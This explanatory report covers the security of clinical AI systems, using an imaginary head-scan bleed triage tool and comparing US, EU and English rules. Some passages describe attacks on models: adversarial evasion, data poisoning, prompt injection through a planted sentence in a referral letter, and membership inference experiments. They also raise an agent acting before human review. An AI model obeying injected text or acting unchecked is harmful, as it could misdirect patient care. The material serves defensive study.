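# Security properties of clinical AI systems: confidentiality, integrity, availability and clinical fallback

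## The path from patient data to clinical decision, and its six security properties

Clinical AI systems take in patient data, such as scans, laboratory results and doctors' notes, and produce outputs that health workers use in patient care, such as a risk score, a draft summary, a warning or a patient's place in a queue. Securing these systems is a branch of information security, which protects information and the machines that handle it from misuse and breakdown. It covers the whole data-to-decision pathway, from the capture of patient data, through the model, to the clinician's decision and the action that follows. A fault at any of these steps can affect the patient even when the model works as its makers intended.

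### A head scan and its place in the queue

A hospital might use AI to bring urgent head scans to a radiologist sooner. For example, a man comes into the emergency department confused after a fall and has a CT scan of his head. If he is bleeding inside the skull, his doctors must decide quickly about surgery, intensive care and drugs to reverse any blood thinner he takes. But other scans are waiting, and the radiologist ordinarily reads them in order of arrival. So the hospital sends a copy of each new head scan to a vendor, whose AI model checks it in the cloud for signs of a bleed. If the model detects any, the hospital's software moves that scan to the top of the reading queue.

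| Step | What enters | What leaves | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT scanner | The patient and an order for a head scan | Image files carrying his name and hospital number | The hospital; the manufacturer services the machine |
| Hospital image archive | The image files | The original scan for the radiologist; a copy for the vendor with a code in place of the name | Hospital IT staff, who also hold the key that matches codes to patients |
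| Vendor's cloud model | The coded copy | A flag if the model detects a suspected bleed, otherwise nothing | The vendor, and the company that rents it computers |
| Reading queue | The list of waiting scans, plus any flags | The same list with flagged scans first | The hospital, through its worklist software |
| Radiologist | The original scan | A written report | The radiologist, under hospital policy |
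| Treatment decision | The report and the patient's condition | Surgery, drugs, observation or discharge | The treating doctors, with the patient |

The hospital is imaginary, but real products have much the same layout. According to a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance file republished by the firm Innolitics, Aidoc's BriefCase consists of a server for the hospital, a server in the cloud and an application on the radiologist's desktop. The software strips identifying details from images before it processes them. Products differ in how they get scans from the archive. With Heuron ICH, another bleed detector in the Innolitics collection, the archive sends the scans instead of the software fetching them, and the software accepts them only from archives on an approved list.

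The imaginary tool keeps to two limits drawn from US regulatory documents. Under the regulation for this class of software, which FindLaw reprints, the software removes no case from the reading queue and runs alongside the standard of care, which remains the default for every patient. The March 2026 clearance letter for Annalise Enterprise, a tool that checks brain scans for tissue killed by a blocked artery, describes software that never lowers a scan's existing priority, according to the copy at Innolitics. The radiologist still reads every scan.

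A promise never to lower a scan's priority protects patients less than it seems to, though, because each scan the model moves up delays the ones it passes. A patient whose bleed the model misses waits behind everyone it flags, rightly or wrongly. These delays can be long. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, cites one deployment in which the median time to detect a bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19.

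### The classic triad, and three additions

Information security has long centred on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Comparitech, a technology review site, traces this grouping to a 1977 publication by the US standards body now called NIST. That publication's definition of computer security already covered accidental harm. NIST still calls the three properties the pillars of information security, in wording reproduced in OpenSSF's *CIA Triad*, and the US security rules for health records define the same three, as FindLaw shows. Chintan Shah, a neuroradiologist, and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic have used the triad to sort the risks of AI in medical imaging. Health Imaging quotes their warning that once patient care depends on AI outputs, downtime and delay can have serious consequences.

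*Confidentiality* means that only those authorized to see patient data and the system's secrets can see them. In the example, confidentiality fails if the hospital's software fails to remove a field containing patients' names and the vendor receives scans with the names attached.

*Integrity* means that nobody has altered data, models, outputs or actions without authorisation, and that no error has corrupted them. For example, if an update scrambles the key that matches codes to patients, the flag for the man's bleed appears on someone else's scan, and that person goes to the top of the queue in his place.

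*Availability* means that the service gives a usable result within the time the clinical task allows. A running service can still be too slow to be useful. In tests of one cloud-hosted bleed detector, summarised by Innolitics, a notification took 0.37 minutes on average, compared with 18.3 minutes under standard care. If the vendor's servers were so busy that each notification took half an hour, the radiologist would often have opened the scan by the time it arrived.

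All three describe the condition of information and services, but they leave out some things a hospital needs to know or do when a patient is waiting. For example, access controls can all work properly while the result is wrong. *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines*, a design for connecting AI to health records, describes how a fully authorised request for data may feed a calculation whose definition has changed, a model approved for a different population, or a display that belongs to another visit. To catch such a mismatch, somebody has to be able to look up what the system used.

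*Data provenance* is a checkable record of where data or a model came from and what has happened to it since. In the example, provenance fails if the vendor replaces its model without recording which version processed which scan. If radiologists find a missed bleed weeks later, nobody can tell whether the old model or the new one missed it.

*Accountability* means that a person or organisation must answer for each output, action and failure, and that staff can trace each one back to them. The two properties depend on each other. According to *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, logs of every reading, writing and inference step make an investigation possible. However, logs do not determine who must answer, and in radiology AI at least three parties could be responsible. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*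 assigns validation and updates to the vendor, configuration and monitoring to the hospital, and the final decision to the clinician. Accountability fails if the queue shows no flags for a whole weekend and nobody was assigned to watch it, while the vendor answers only for its cloud and the IT department only for the network.

Both properties are related to the triad, since NIST includes authenticity and non-repudiation (ensuring that people cannot later deny what they did) under integrity. *Clinical fallback* is less closely related. It is a prepared way for staff to deliver the same care safely when the AI is absent or they cannot trust it. An office that loses its software can often restore it and catch up the next day, but a patient with a bleed in the skull cannot wait that long. Fallback fails if the tool stops and the department's emergency doctors have long since stopped telephoning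 about suspected bleeds. The regulation makes the standard of care the default, but it does not guarantee that staff are still in practice.

Regulators have not given equal weight even to the three classic properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Understanding the Risks and Benefits of Implementing AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Systems* describes regulation in most countries as narrowly focused on confidentiality, while concern grows about ransomware that locks clinicians out of their data and automated systems that fail to alert staff when a patient's condition changes.

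### Attack, accident and ordinary error

Any of the six properties can fail through attack or accident. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, or an expired security certificate can cut the hospital off from the cloud model. An intruder or a badly tested update can swap flags between patients. The cause makes no difference to the patient, but it matters to the hospital, mainly for prevention. Ordinary testing will find many accidental faults, whereas an attacker looks for cases that nobody tested and may hide the evidence. Legal definitions can miss accidents. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines integrity as the absence of unauthorised alteration or destruction, which fits an intruder's changes better than an authorised engineer's mistakes.

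A model can also make errors when its security is intact. Hall (2025) reported the FDA's clearance of Scaida BrainCT-ICH, a bleed detector that, according to its developer, flags 86.7% of real bleeds (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 88.7% of bleed-free scans unflagged (its specificity). At those rates, in 1,000 scans of which 100 show bleeds, it would miss about 13 bleeds and raise about 102 false alarms, more than the 87 or so bleeds it would correctly flag. Performance can also vary with circumstances. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a 2026 study in an emergency department, found high accuracy overall but a relative decline during night shifts.

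This is a question of accuracy and belongs to clinical validation, but it also complicates security because ordinary errors can hide tampering. Across a hundred bleeds, the number of misses typically varies by three or four in either direction by chance alone. An attack that added a few more would be hard to distinguish from chance for quite a while. To notice it, a hospital would first have to know its tool's normal error rate, perhaps separately for nights.

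### Outages and silent failures

In an outage, the service stops and people can usually tell. In a silent failure, the system keeps running but returns wrong results without an alarm. The scrambled key is a silent failure because flags still arrive at about the usual rate, but for the wrong patients.

Triage tools blur this distinction because a scan that never reached the model produces no flag, just like a scan with no suspected bleed. To the radiologist, a lost connection looks the same as a period with no suspected bleeds. The harm depends on how people interpret a missing flag, since a doctor who finds it reassuring will also be reassured when the connection has failed. The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to health care providers about similar tools for blocked brain arteries, warned that an unflagged scan may still show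 a blockage. The agency wrote the letter because real-world reports suggested that providers might not know what the tools were for.

One remedy is for the vendor to return a message for every scan, including "checked, nothing found", so that a missing message stands out. *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines* describes a design that applies this idea more generally. When something a step depends on is missing or incompatible, staff must be able to detect it, and the system must not record the step as a success.

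### Who might cause harm, and with what access

The survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts deliberate attackers in healthcare into five groups by their access and motives. Patients generally have no access to the AI, but they can falsify data they supply themselves, for instance in telemedicine, to hide a stigmatised condition or climb a waiting list for surgery. The man in the scanner has little opportunity to do this, since the hospital takes the measurement. Healthcare practitioners can submit cases to the model and choose what goes into them, usually without seeing its inner workings. The survey suggests they might do so for money, through unnecessary treatment or bills for services that no patient received. It cites a US case in which prosecutors charged 193 people, 76 of them medical professionals, over fraud that cost $1.6 billion. As the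 survey describes it, the case did not involve AI, so it is evidence only of motive.

The company that supplies the model may control the training data, the model, or both. Security researchers typically assume that such a supplier is "honest but curious", meaning that it runs the model faithfully but may look at data it isn't authorised to see. Insurers and other outside organisations may have the most money at stake, but they have little access and would probably need an insider's help. Cybercriminals start with no control over the model or its training data. They get in by deceiving staff or through known weaknesses in image archives and outdated operating systems. Once inside, they can shut down diagnostic systems, steal records or tamper with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves (data poisoning).

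Hospital IT staff are hard to place in this scheme, which defines practitioners as people working at or near the point of care. In the example, the IT staff run the archive and hold the key to the patients' codes, so they arguably have the most access of any insiders.

Chang and colleagues found that how much an attack achieves depends heavily on the attacker's access. With full knowledge of BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text, they cut its accuracy to 5% on 100 images it had previously classified correctly, using changes too small for a person to notice. They also simulated an attacker who knows nothing about the target and corrupts training data for a model that outlines organs on CT scans. Corrupting 10% of the training set lowered the model's overlap score (where 1 is a perfect match) by only 0.03, to 0.88.

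### Where research has looked

Researchers have studied some of these threats far more than others. Chang and colleagues collected 101 papers on the security and privacy of healthcare AI and report that 43.8% of the studies they surveyed dealt with evasion, in which an attacker alters the input to a trained model so that it gives a wrong answer. Only 8.2% dealt with availability. Diagnosis from images accounted for 41.1% of the studies, and prediction of disease risk for 2%. The head-scan tool therefore belongs to the best-studied clinical use, but it depends on a remote service, which exposes it to one of the least-studied threats.

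These shares are rough. The first three do not match whole numbers of papers out of 101 (they would fit 32, 6 and 30 out of 73), so they are probably shares of a subset. Most of the searches also required the word "attack" or "defense", so they would have missed a study of an ordinary hospital outage.

Newer work has widened the range of systems studied more than the range of threats. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, published in January 2026, draws on 41 studies of image models, language models and systems that learn by trial and error, but its subject is still integrity. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) scores models on evasion and privacy together. *A Practical Framework for Evaluating Medical AI Security* (2025) proposes tests for medical AI across specialties from emergency medicine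 to dermatology, but leaves the number of test scenarios to later work. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) is broader. It maps the record of attacks on healthcare onto five parts of a hospital's AI installation, including the supply chain, where an attacker could plant a tampered model without touching the hospital's own systems. Nobody seems to have recounted the shares. The impression that availability still lags comes from a handful of papers, and a proper count might correct it.

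The growing attention to language models makes sense because they can fail in ways that a bleed detector cannot. The detector gives one narrow answer, and the usual worry is that it is wrong, perhaps because the hospital's patients differ from those in the training data. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describe how models that generate text can write fluent prose that omits a critical alternative, builds on a false premise or sounds more certain than it should. Attackers can also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a language model reads so that the model follows them. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) lists prompt injection and manipulation of retrieved documents among the attacks that can influence medical decisions. If the hospital added a language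 model to draft reports from the scan and the patient's old letters, a sentence planted in a referral letter could change the draft.

The radiologist would see that draft before it was used. An AI agent, which carries out a series of steps using other software, may act before she can review its output. If it has permission to order a second scan and page the surgeon, a wrong output can trigger both before anyone has checked it. Baydili and colleagues therefore want agents to have limited permissions, auditable records, a way to recover from errors and a way to hand the case to a human.

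## What security frameworks for healthcare AI require

A US hospital that buys the head-scan tool has several sets of rules to consider, written by different bodies for different readers. Some are law, some are a regulator's advice on how to meet the law, and some are guidance that binds only the organisations that adopt it. The wording does not always show which is which, because voluntary documents also use the word "must".

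### The health sector's own guide

The most detailed of these for a hospital using AI is the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026). The council is a coalition of private healthcare organisations that advises the US government on threats to the sector. Its cybersecurity working group has almost 500 members, including hospitals, insurers, drug companies and device makers. The guide is dated May 2026, and the council's press release, *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026), came out on 1 June.

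The guide is voluntary, and using it does not guarantee compliance with any law. It uses "must" for baseline requirements, "should" for strongly recommended practices and "may" for optional extras. A hospital that adopts the guide is supposed to turn each "must" into an enforceable internal rule, and the requirement is not binding until it does.

Some of the wording would be hard to convert. Hospitals "must" encrypt all AI data and "must" have a manual fallback for every AI system in a clinical workflow, but only "should" set a recovery time objective (the longest acceptable outage for a service). To check that nobody has altered a model, "governance mandates" digital fingerprints and signatures. "Mandates" is not one of the three defined words, though a compliance officer would probably read it as "must".

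The three people who led the group that wrote the guide work for Google, the hospital system McLaren Health, and Censinet, which sells risk-management software to healthcare organisations. Google and Censinet have a commercial interest in how hospitals vet and buy AI. This is not evidence that anyone slanted the guide, and parts of it are demanding of vendors. For high-risk systems, it says hospitals should require an AI bill of materials, which lists the models, data sources, software and outside services in a product. As a concession to vendors that call their training data proprietary, it lets the hospital decide how brief a summary to accept.

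How much work the guide expects depends on a system's risk tier. The model policy in its appendix has four:

| Tier | What belongs in it | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Direct clinical decisions; life-safety; FDA-regulated products; patient data on a large scale | Full assessment, committee approval, continuous monitoring |
| High | Influence on clinical workflows; significant patient data; operational dependency | Comprehensive assessment, committee review, periodic monitoring |
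| Moderate | Administrative automation with limited patient data | Standard assessment, department review |
| Low | General productivity tools without patient data | Brief assessment, entry in the inventory |

The head-scan tool is hard to place in a tier. It influences a workflow but leaves the decision to the radiologist, which suggests the high tier. However, it is also an FDA-regulated product, and a patient could die if it fails, which suggests the critical tier. The policy does not specify whether a system must meet all of a tier's criteria or only one, so a cautious hospital would choose critical. The reassessment intervals are also odd. Critical systems need a reassessment every year and high-risk systems need a "biannual" one, which normally means twice a year but may have been intended to mean every two years.

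A second scale has five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, software assists a person who keeps full control. At the highest, it works without human oversight, which the Health Sector Coordinating Council considers theoretical in clinical care for now. The Council's example of level 2, where people must approve the system's actions, is radiology AI that flags anomalies. Its example of level 3, where the system carries out decisions within set limits while people supervise, is a triage bot. The head-scan tool fits partly in both levels because it flags anomalies but reorders the queue without anyone approving the change first.

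The levels also leave out what a system can do. According to the guide, a level 2 system with access to other software may be more dangerous than a level 3 system without it. In a further note, the guide states that the FDA does not judge devices by these levels but looks at specific risks of automation, such as automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) and the decay of manual skills.

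The guide's most demanding part may be its five-point maturity scale, which rates how well developed a hospital's governance is. The guide requires a hospital to reach at least level 4 before deploying high-risk systems such as clinical diagnostics. At that level, governance is part of purchasing and change management, and the hospital regularly measures and audits its controls. Yet the guide lets hospitals with fewer than 200 beds assign AI governance to an existing committee and a part-time coordinator. Few such hospitals seem likely to reach level 4, so the requirement, if read literally, would keep the head-scan tool out of many of them.

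### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

The head-scan tool is a medical device under US law. Congress excluded some decision-support software from that category, but not software that analyses medical images, as Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* explains. The vendor therefore needs the FDA's permission to sell the tool.

The FDA's main text on device security is *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a final guidance issued on 3 February 2026 to replace a June 2025 version. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, the new version updated references to match a new regulation on manufacturers' quality management. The guidance applies to devices that contain software, whether or not they connect to a network, and recommends what security information manufacturers should submit to the FDA. It is not binding.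 It uses "should" for suggestions, and manufacturers may satisfy the law in another way.

The relevant law includes Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which covers "cyber devices", roughly those with software that can connect to the internet. Their manufacturers must plan for vulnerabilities that emerge after sale, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and supply a list of software components. The head-scan tool runs in a vendor's cloud, so it would almost certainly count. *Understanding the Risks and Benefits of Implementing AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Systems* notes that the new rules do not apply to the millions of devices already in use. If the hospital's CT scanner is fifteen years old, the AI tool may be the only device in the path built under these rules.

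The FDA's general guidance on AI-enabled devices still appears to be a draft. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, described it as a 67-page document covering products from development to management after sale. The FDA placed the final version on its "B-list" for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, meaning that it intended to publish the guidance "as resources permit" (*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*).

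The FDA has finalised one narrower AI guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Under such a plan, the FDA authorises certain changes to a model in advance, so the vendor of the head-scan tool could retrain its model within the agreed limits without a new submission. The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises hospitals to ask whether a product has a plan and what it allows. This advice seems sound, because no new clearance would alert hospitals to a change made under the plan.

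Rules for generative AI are at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments. The paper proposes rating the devices' risk on two axes, one of which is how much a device does and how independently (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The paper creates no duties for a hospital that uses a language model to draft radiology reports, or for the model's supplier.

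### The HIPAA Security Rule

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, is binding on insurers, most hospitals and other providers, and their "business associates", the companies that handle patient information for them. The vendor of the head-scan tool would normally be a business associate. Section 164.306 requires all of them to ensure the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient information. Section 164.308 also requires them to name a security official and have a contingency plan, and Section 164.312 requires them to record activity in their systems.

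The rule protects patient information, which is narrower than protecting a clinical service. If the vendor's cloud fails but every scan is still readable in the hospital's archive, the information is arguably still available, even though the reading queue no longer flags urgent scans. The contingency plan must include procedures for an "emergency mode", but their purpose is to keep patient information secure during the emergency, and the rule does not cover how doctors would find the urgent scans.

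Some safeguards in the rule, including encryption, are "addressable", which means an organisation may use an alternative if it documents why the safeguard is not reasonable in its circumstances. In January 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed to remove most of this flexibility and to require procedures for restoring certain systems within 72 hours. These changes are binding only if the department finalises them. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's May 2026 list of applicable laws includes the existing rule but no revision of it.

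### European and English rules

The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers of high-risk AI systems and on the organisations that use them (deployers). A medical device with AI is high-risk if EU law already requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic software. Article 12 requires such systems to record events automatically. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against data poisoning and inputs designed to mislead the model.

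None of these three articles applies yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, which would include the head-scan tool.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021 and mainly binds manufacturers. Annex I requires them to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. They must also set out the minimum security measures that a device needs from the network it runs on. A hospital can use this information to see what its network should provide, although the annex places no duty on the hospital.

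NHS England has two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. Both are mandatory in England under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. Each requires a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician, a hazard log, and a written case that the system is safe enough to use. Because they address safety, the standards cover a security failure when it could harm a patient. A leak of names that did not affect care would fall largely outside them.

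### Voluntary frameworks from NIST and the Joint Commission

NIST publishes two general frameworks that healthcare documents often draw on. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (2024) lists outcomes an organisation should achieve in protecting its systems and recovering from incidents. Both are voluntary and neither is specific to medicine, so a hospital could follow both and still have no plan for reading head scans when its AI tool is unavailable.

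The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, issued joint guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. Its seven elements are governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. The guidance is voluntary, but hospitals have reason to pay attention to it because losing accreditation can affect how they get paid. The Health Sector Coordinating Council tells hospitals to expect accreditation requirements specific to AI.

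### Coverage of the six properties

In the table below, "required" means that those covered by the text must comply. The sector council's guide covers only organisations that adopt it. The table omits the FDA's draft on AI devices, and its entries for the Joint Commission guidance are based on that guidance's seven elements.

| Framework | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Data provenance | Accountability | Clinical fallback |
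|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Sector Coordinating Council guide | Required ("Data Protection") | Required ("Data Protection") | Recommended ("Integration with Business Continuity Planning") | Recommended ("Data Quality and Sourcing") | Required (Appendix E, part 1) | Required ("Manual Fallback Procedures") |
| FDA device cybersecurity guidance and Section 524B | Recommended (Appendix 1, "Confidentiality") | Recommended (Appendix 1, "Code, Data, and Execution Integrity") | Recommended (Appendix 1, "Resiliency and Recovery") | Required for software components only (524B(b)(3)) | Recommended, as logging (Appendix 1, "Event Detection and Logging") | Absent |
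| HIPAA Security Rule | Required (164.306(a)) | Required (164.306(a)) | Required (164.306(a)) | Absent | Required (164.308(a)(2)) | Absent |
| EU AI Act, once its high-risk duties apply | Required (Art. 15(5)) | Required (Art. 15(5)) | Required in part, as resilience to faults (Art. 15(4)) | Required (Art. 10(2)) | Required (Art. 17(1)) | Absent; Art. 14 covers override and stopping |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Required (Annex I, 17.2) | Required (Annex I, 17.2 and 18.8) | Required, as reliability (Annex I, 17.1) | Required for the device only (Art. 27) | Required (Arts. 10 and 15) | Absent |
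| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Absent | Absent by name | Absent by name | Absent | Required (clinical safety officer) | Absent by name |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Recommended (3.3) | Recommended (3.3) | Recommended (3.3) | Recommended (3.4) | Recommended (3.4) | Recommended in general terms (GOVERN 6.2) |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Recommended (PR.DS-01) | Recommended (PR.DS-01) | Recommended (PR.DS-01) | Recommended for incident data only (RS.AN-07) | Recommended (GV.RR-01) | Absent |
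| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Recommended (data security) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Recommended (governance) | Absent |

No framework in the table lists all six properties as one set. The council's guide covers them all, but in separate chapters, and its risk assessment uses a different set of six headings: clinical safety, privacy, bias, security, legal compliance and ethics. NIST's AI framework covers the second most. It recommends contingency plans for failures of high-risk AI from outside suppliers, but does not cover how patients would receive care in the meantime.

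Although the row for the English standards reads "Absent by name", following them can still lead to a clinical fallback, but only if somebody thinks of the hazard that calls for one. A manufacturer that follows DCB0129 properly would list a lost connection as a hazard, and a hospital might then adopt a manual procedure to deal with it.

### Whether regulation favours confidentiality

The American, European and English texts in the table do not seem to regulate mainly for confidentiality. HIPAA, the most likely example of a privacy law, gives confidentiality, integrity and availability equal standing in a single sentence. Device regulation, if anything, emphasizes availability more. The FDA explains why security matters by citing two attacks that mainly disrupted availability: the WannaCry ransomware, which affected hospitals worldwide, and a 2020 attack that forced a German hospital to divert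 patients. *Understanding the Risks and Benefits of Implementing AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Systems* claims that most countries regulate mainly for confidentiality, but it relies on a citation and does not compare any laws. The table covers too few countries to settle that broader claim.

The claim is more accurate about what happens after a failure. HIPAA's separate breach rule requires a hospital to notify patients when someone has improperly obtained or seen their records, but not when a triage tool stops working for a weekend. Similarly, the contract terms recommended in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's voluntary guide give vendors at most 72 hours to report a breach of customer data and set a similar limit for a compromised model, but set no deadline for reporting an outage.

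The written requirements cover integrity better than the article suggests. They cover availability less well, mostly because the binding US rule for hospitals applies its availability requirement to records, and an AI service can be down for days while all records remain available.

### Duties on manufacturers and duties on hospitals

US rules on the security of the AI tool itself apply mostly to its manufacturer. *Understanding the Risks and Benefits of Implementing AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Systems* describes a clear shift of responsibility towards manufacturers, though hospitals are still expected to install security updates and control which devices can reach one another on their networks. The FDA also says manufacturers share responsibility for device security with health facilities, clinicians and patients. But its guidance covers what manufacturers submit, and the agency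 has no equivalent guidance telling hospitals how to run the tool safely. HIPAA does bind hospitals, but its requirements concern their patient records.

Suppose the hospital updates its image archive and breaks the link that sends head scans to the vendor. The vendor's model still works as the FDA cleared it, and every scan is intact, private and readable. But no flags arrive, so radiologists read the scans in order of arrival. Neither Section 524B nor the HIPAA Security Rule clearly requires anyone to detect the failure. The hospital might still be liable, since the Health Sector Coordinating Council lists failure to monitor AI as a possible ground for negligence, but a court would decide that only after a patient was harmed.

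FDA reporting rules leave part of this gap open. Hospitals and manufacturers must both report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again, but hospitals can choose whether to report these. If the broken link delayed several scans and nobody was hurt, the hospital would not have to tell the FDA, and the vendor might not know about the failure.

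The two sets of duties are easy to confuse. Even the council's guide at one point cites Section 524B, the law on device manufacturers, as the source of the HIPAA rules, though a later passage describes it correctly. A hospital that relied on the first passage might think that a vendor's compliance with device law met the hospital's own obligations. Elsewhere the guide states that a healthcare organisation cannot fully delegate the governance of AI to its vendors. Its table of responsibilities covers a system from purchase to retirement and never makes the vendor responsible or accountable for a task. Hospital staff consult the vendor, and the hospital's own officers and committees are accountable.

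That allocation assumes a hospital has staff to do the work. The guide lets hospitals without such staff rely on the vendor's security tests, with some local testing of the connections between systems. This is practical, but it gives the smallest hospitals the least independent knowledge of the tool. The local testing matters most here, because a vendor's tests of its own model would not find the broken link to the archive.

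European law gives the user more duties. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, Article 26 will require a hospital to give competent people oversight of the system, monitor its operation and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The English standards already go further in one respect, because they require a safety case from both the vendor and the hospital. The vendor would have to consider what happens when scans stop reaching its model, and the hospital would have to consider what the same failure would mean for its own department and night staffing, but neither standard prescribes a remedy.

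## Keeping patient data confidential

By the time the radiologist reads the man's head scan, several copies of it exist. The scanner may keep one for a few days, the archive and the hospital's backup system each hold another, and the vendor's cloud has the coded copy. Anyone who breaks into one of these stores, or intercepts the transfer to the vendor, can take the scan without accessing the AI model. Hospitals suffered breaches like this long before they bought AI. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) argue for privacy tests on AI models partly by citing a $20 million lawsuit that Stanford Hospital faced in 2011 over leaked patient records, but the records themselves were leaked in that case, and no test of a model would have prevented it.

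### Prompts, logs and answers

The bleed detector adds one outside copy of each scan. A language model that drafts reports would add more outside copies of patient data that are harder to track. The hospital's software sends the model a prompt, which might contain the referral letter, the drug list and last year's discharge summary. The vendor may log the prompt and the answer so that its engineers can investigate faults, and a subcontractor that runs the logging service may hold another copy. The scan is sent under a code instead of the patient's name, but a letter has names in the middle of sentences, where software that strips identifiers is more likely to miss them.

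Many of these systems also have a retrieval database, a searchable store of documents from which the software picks passages to add to the prompt. If the search covers every letter in the hospital regardless of who is asking, a receptionist's question about an appointment could bring back a psychiatric letter. The database usually stores each passage with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Embeddings may reveal patient information even though they look meaningless. Tonekaboni and colleagues trained a classifier to recover sensitive diagnoses from the embeddings of EHRMamba2, a model of health records, and it did no better than chance. But when they had the same model continue a patient's record, it predicted those diagnoses clearly better than chance, so a better classifier might have recovered some information about them from the embeddings too.

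An answer can also reach the wrong person without an intruder. If a radiologist switches patients while a draft is still loading, and the software attaches the draft to whichever record is open, the first patient's history ends up in the second patient's report. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because everyone involved was authorized to see some patient data.

### What a trained model can give away

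Training creates a different kind of leak, one that could not happen if the developer had trained the model on other people's records. A stolen log exposes the man's letter whichever model answered the prompt. But if the vendor trained its model on his records, a stranger who has never seen any stored copy could learn something about him by using the model. Deleting his records afterwards does not prevent this, because the numbers the model learned from them stay the same.

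Patient data can enter a model at more than one point. According to *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026), developers mostly build large clinical models from data made harder to trace to individual patients, but hospitals may then fine-tune them (train them further) on local records that still identify patients. Vendors may also fine-tune them to fit a hospital's workflow.

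Leaks of this kind depend on memorisation. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, define it in the standard way, as the change in a model's predictions on a record that results from including that record in the training data. Researchers measure it by training many models, some without the record, and comparing the results. Memorisation is hard to distinguish from ordinary medical learning. Tonekaboni and colleagues give the example of a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, for whom a good model should suggest tuberculosis. If the patient has only high blood pressure and knee pain, a model that suggests tuberculosis because his diagnosis was in its training data has memorised that diagnosis.

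*Membership inference* means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given patient's record was in its training data. This is possible because models tend to make slightly more confident predictions on records they were trained on. The difference grows when a model fits its training data too closely (overfitting). *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* warns that the small patient groups available to a single hospital often lead to overfitting.

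Whether a person's membership in the training data is worth hiding depends on who else is in it. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) points out that revealing membership may be harmless for a model of the general population. For a model that predicts how patients will respond to cancer immunotherapy, membership reveals that the person has cancer. For the head-scan tool, it would reveal that the man once had a head scan at a hospital that supplied data, which most people would probably not mind.

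A simple measure of an attack's success is the share of training patients it identifies as members of the training set (the true-positive rate) minus the share of other patients it identifies as members (the false-positive rate). Random guessing scores zero on average, and a perfect attack scores 100 percentage points.

### Experiments on language and health-record models

By this measure, Llemr, a clinical language model that answers questions about health records, leaks very little. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) attacked it using 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 that its developers had held back. All the pairs were based on MIMIC-IV, a research collection of de-identified hospital records. The simulated attacker could submit each pair and see the probability the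 model assigned to the answer. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 1.46% of the training pairs, compared with 1% for random guessing. At 10%, it identified 13.34%, compared with 10%. Rewording the questions hardly changed the results, which matters because a real attacker would rarely know the exact training text.

At the stricter setting, the attacker flagged about 146 members and 100 non-members as members. Half the candidates were members, which made the attack look more accurate. If only one in a hundred had been, about 98% of the people it flagged would have been non-members. Many commercial products also don't show users the probabilities that the attack needs. However, this was a preliminary study of fairly simple attacks, and Nemecek and colleagues cite work from 2021 that found leakage of up to 7% in some clinical language models.

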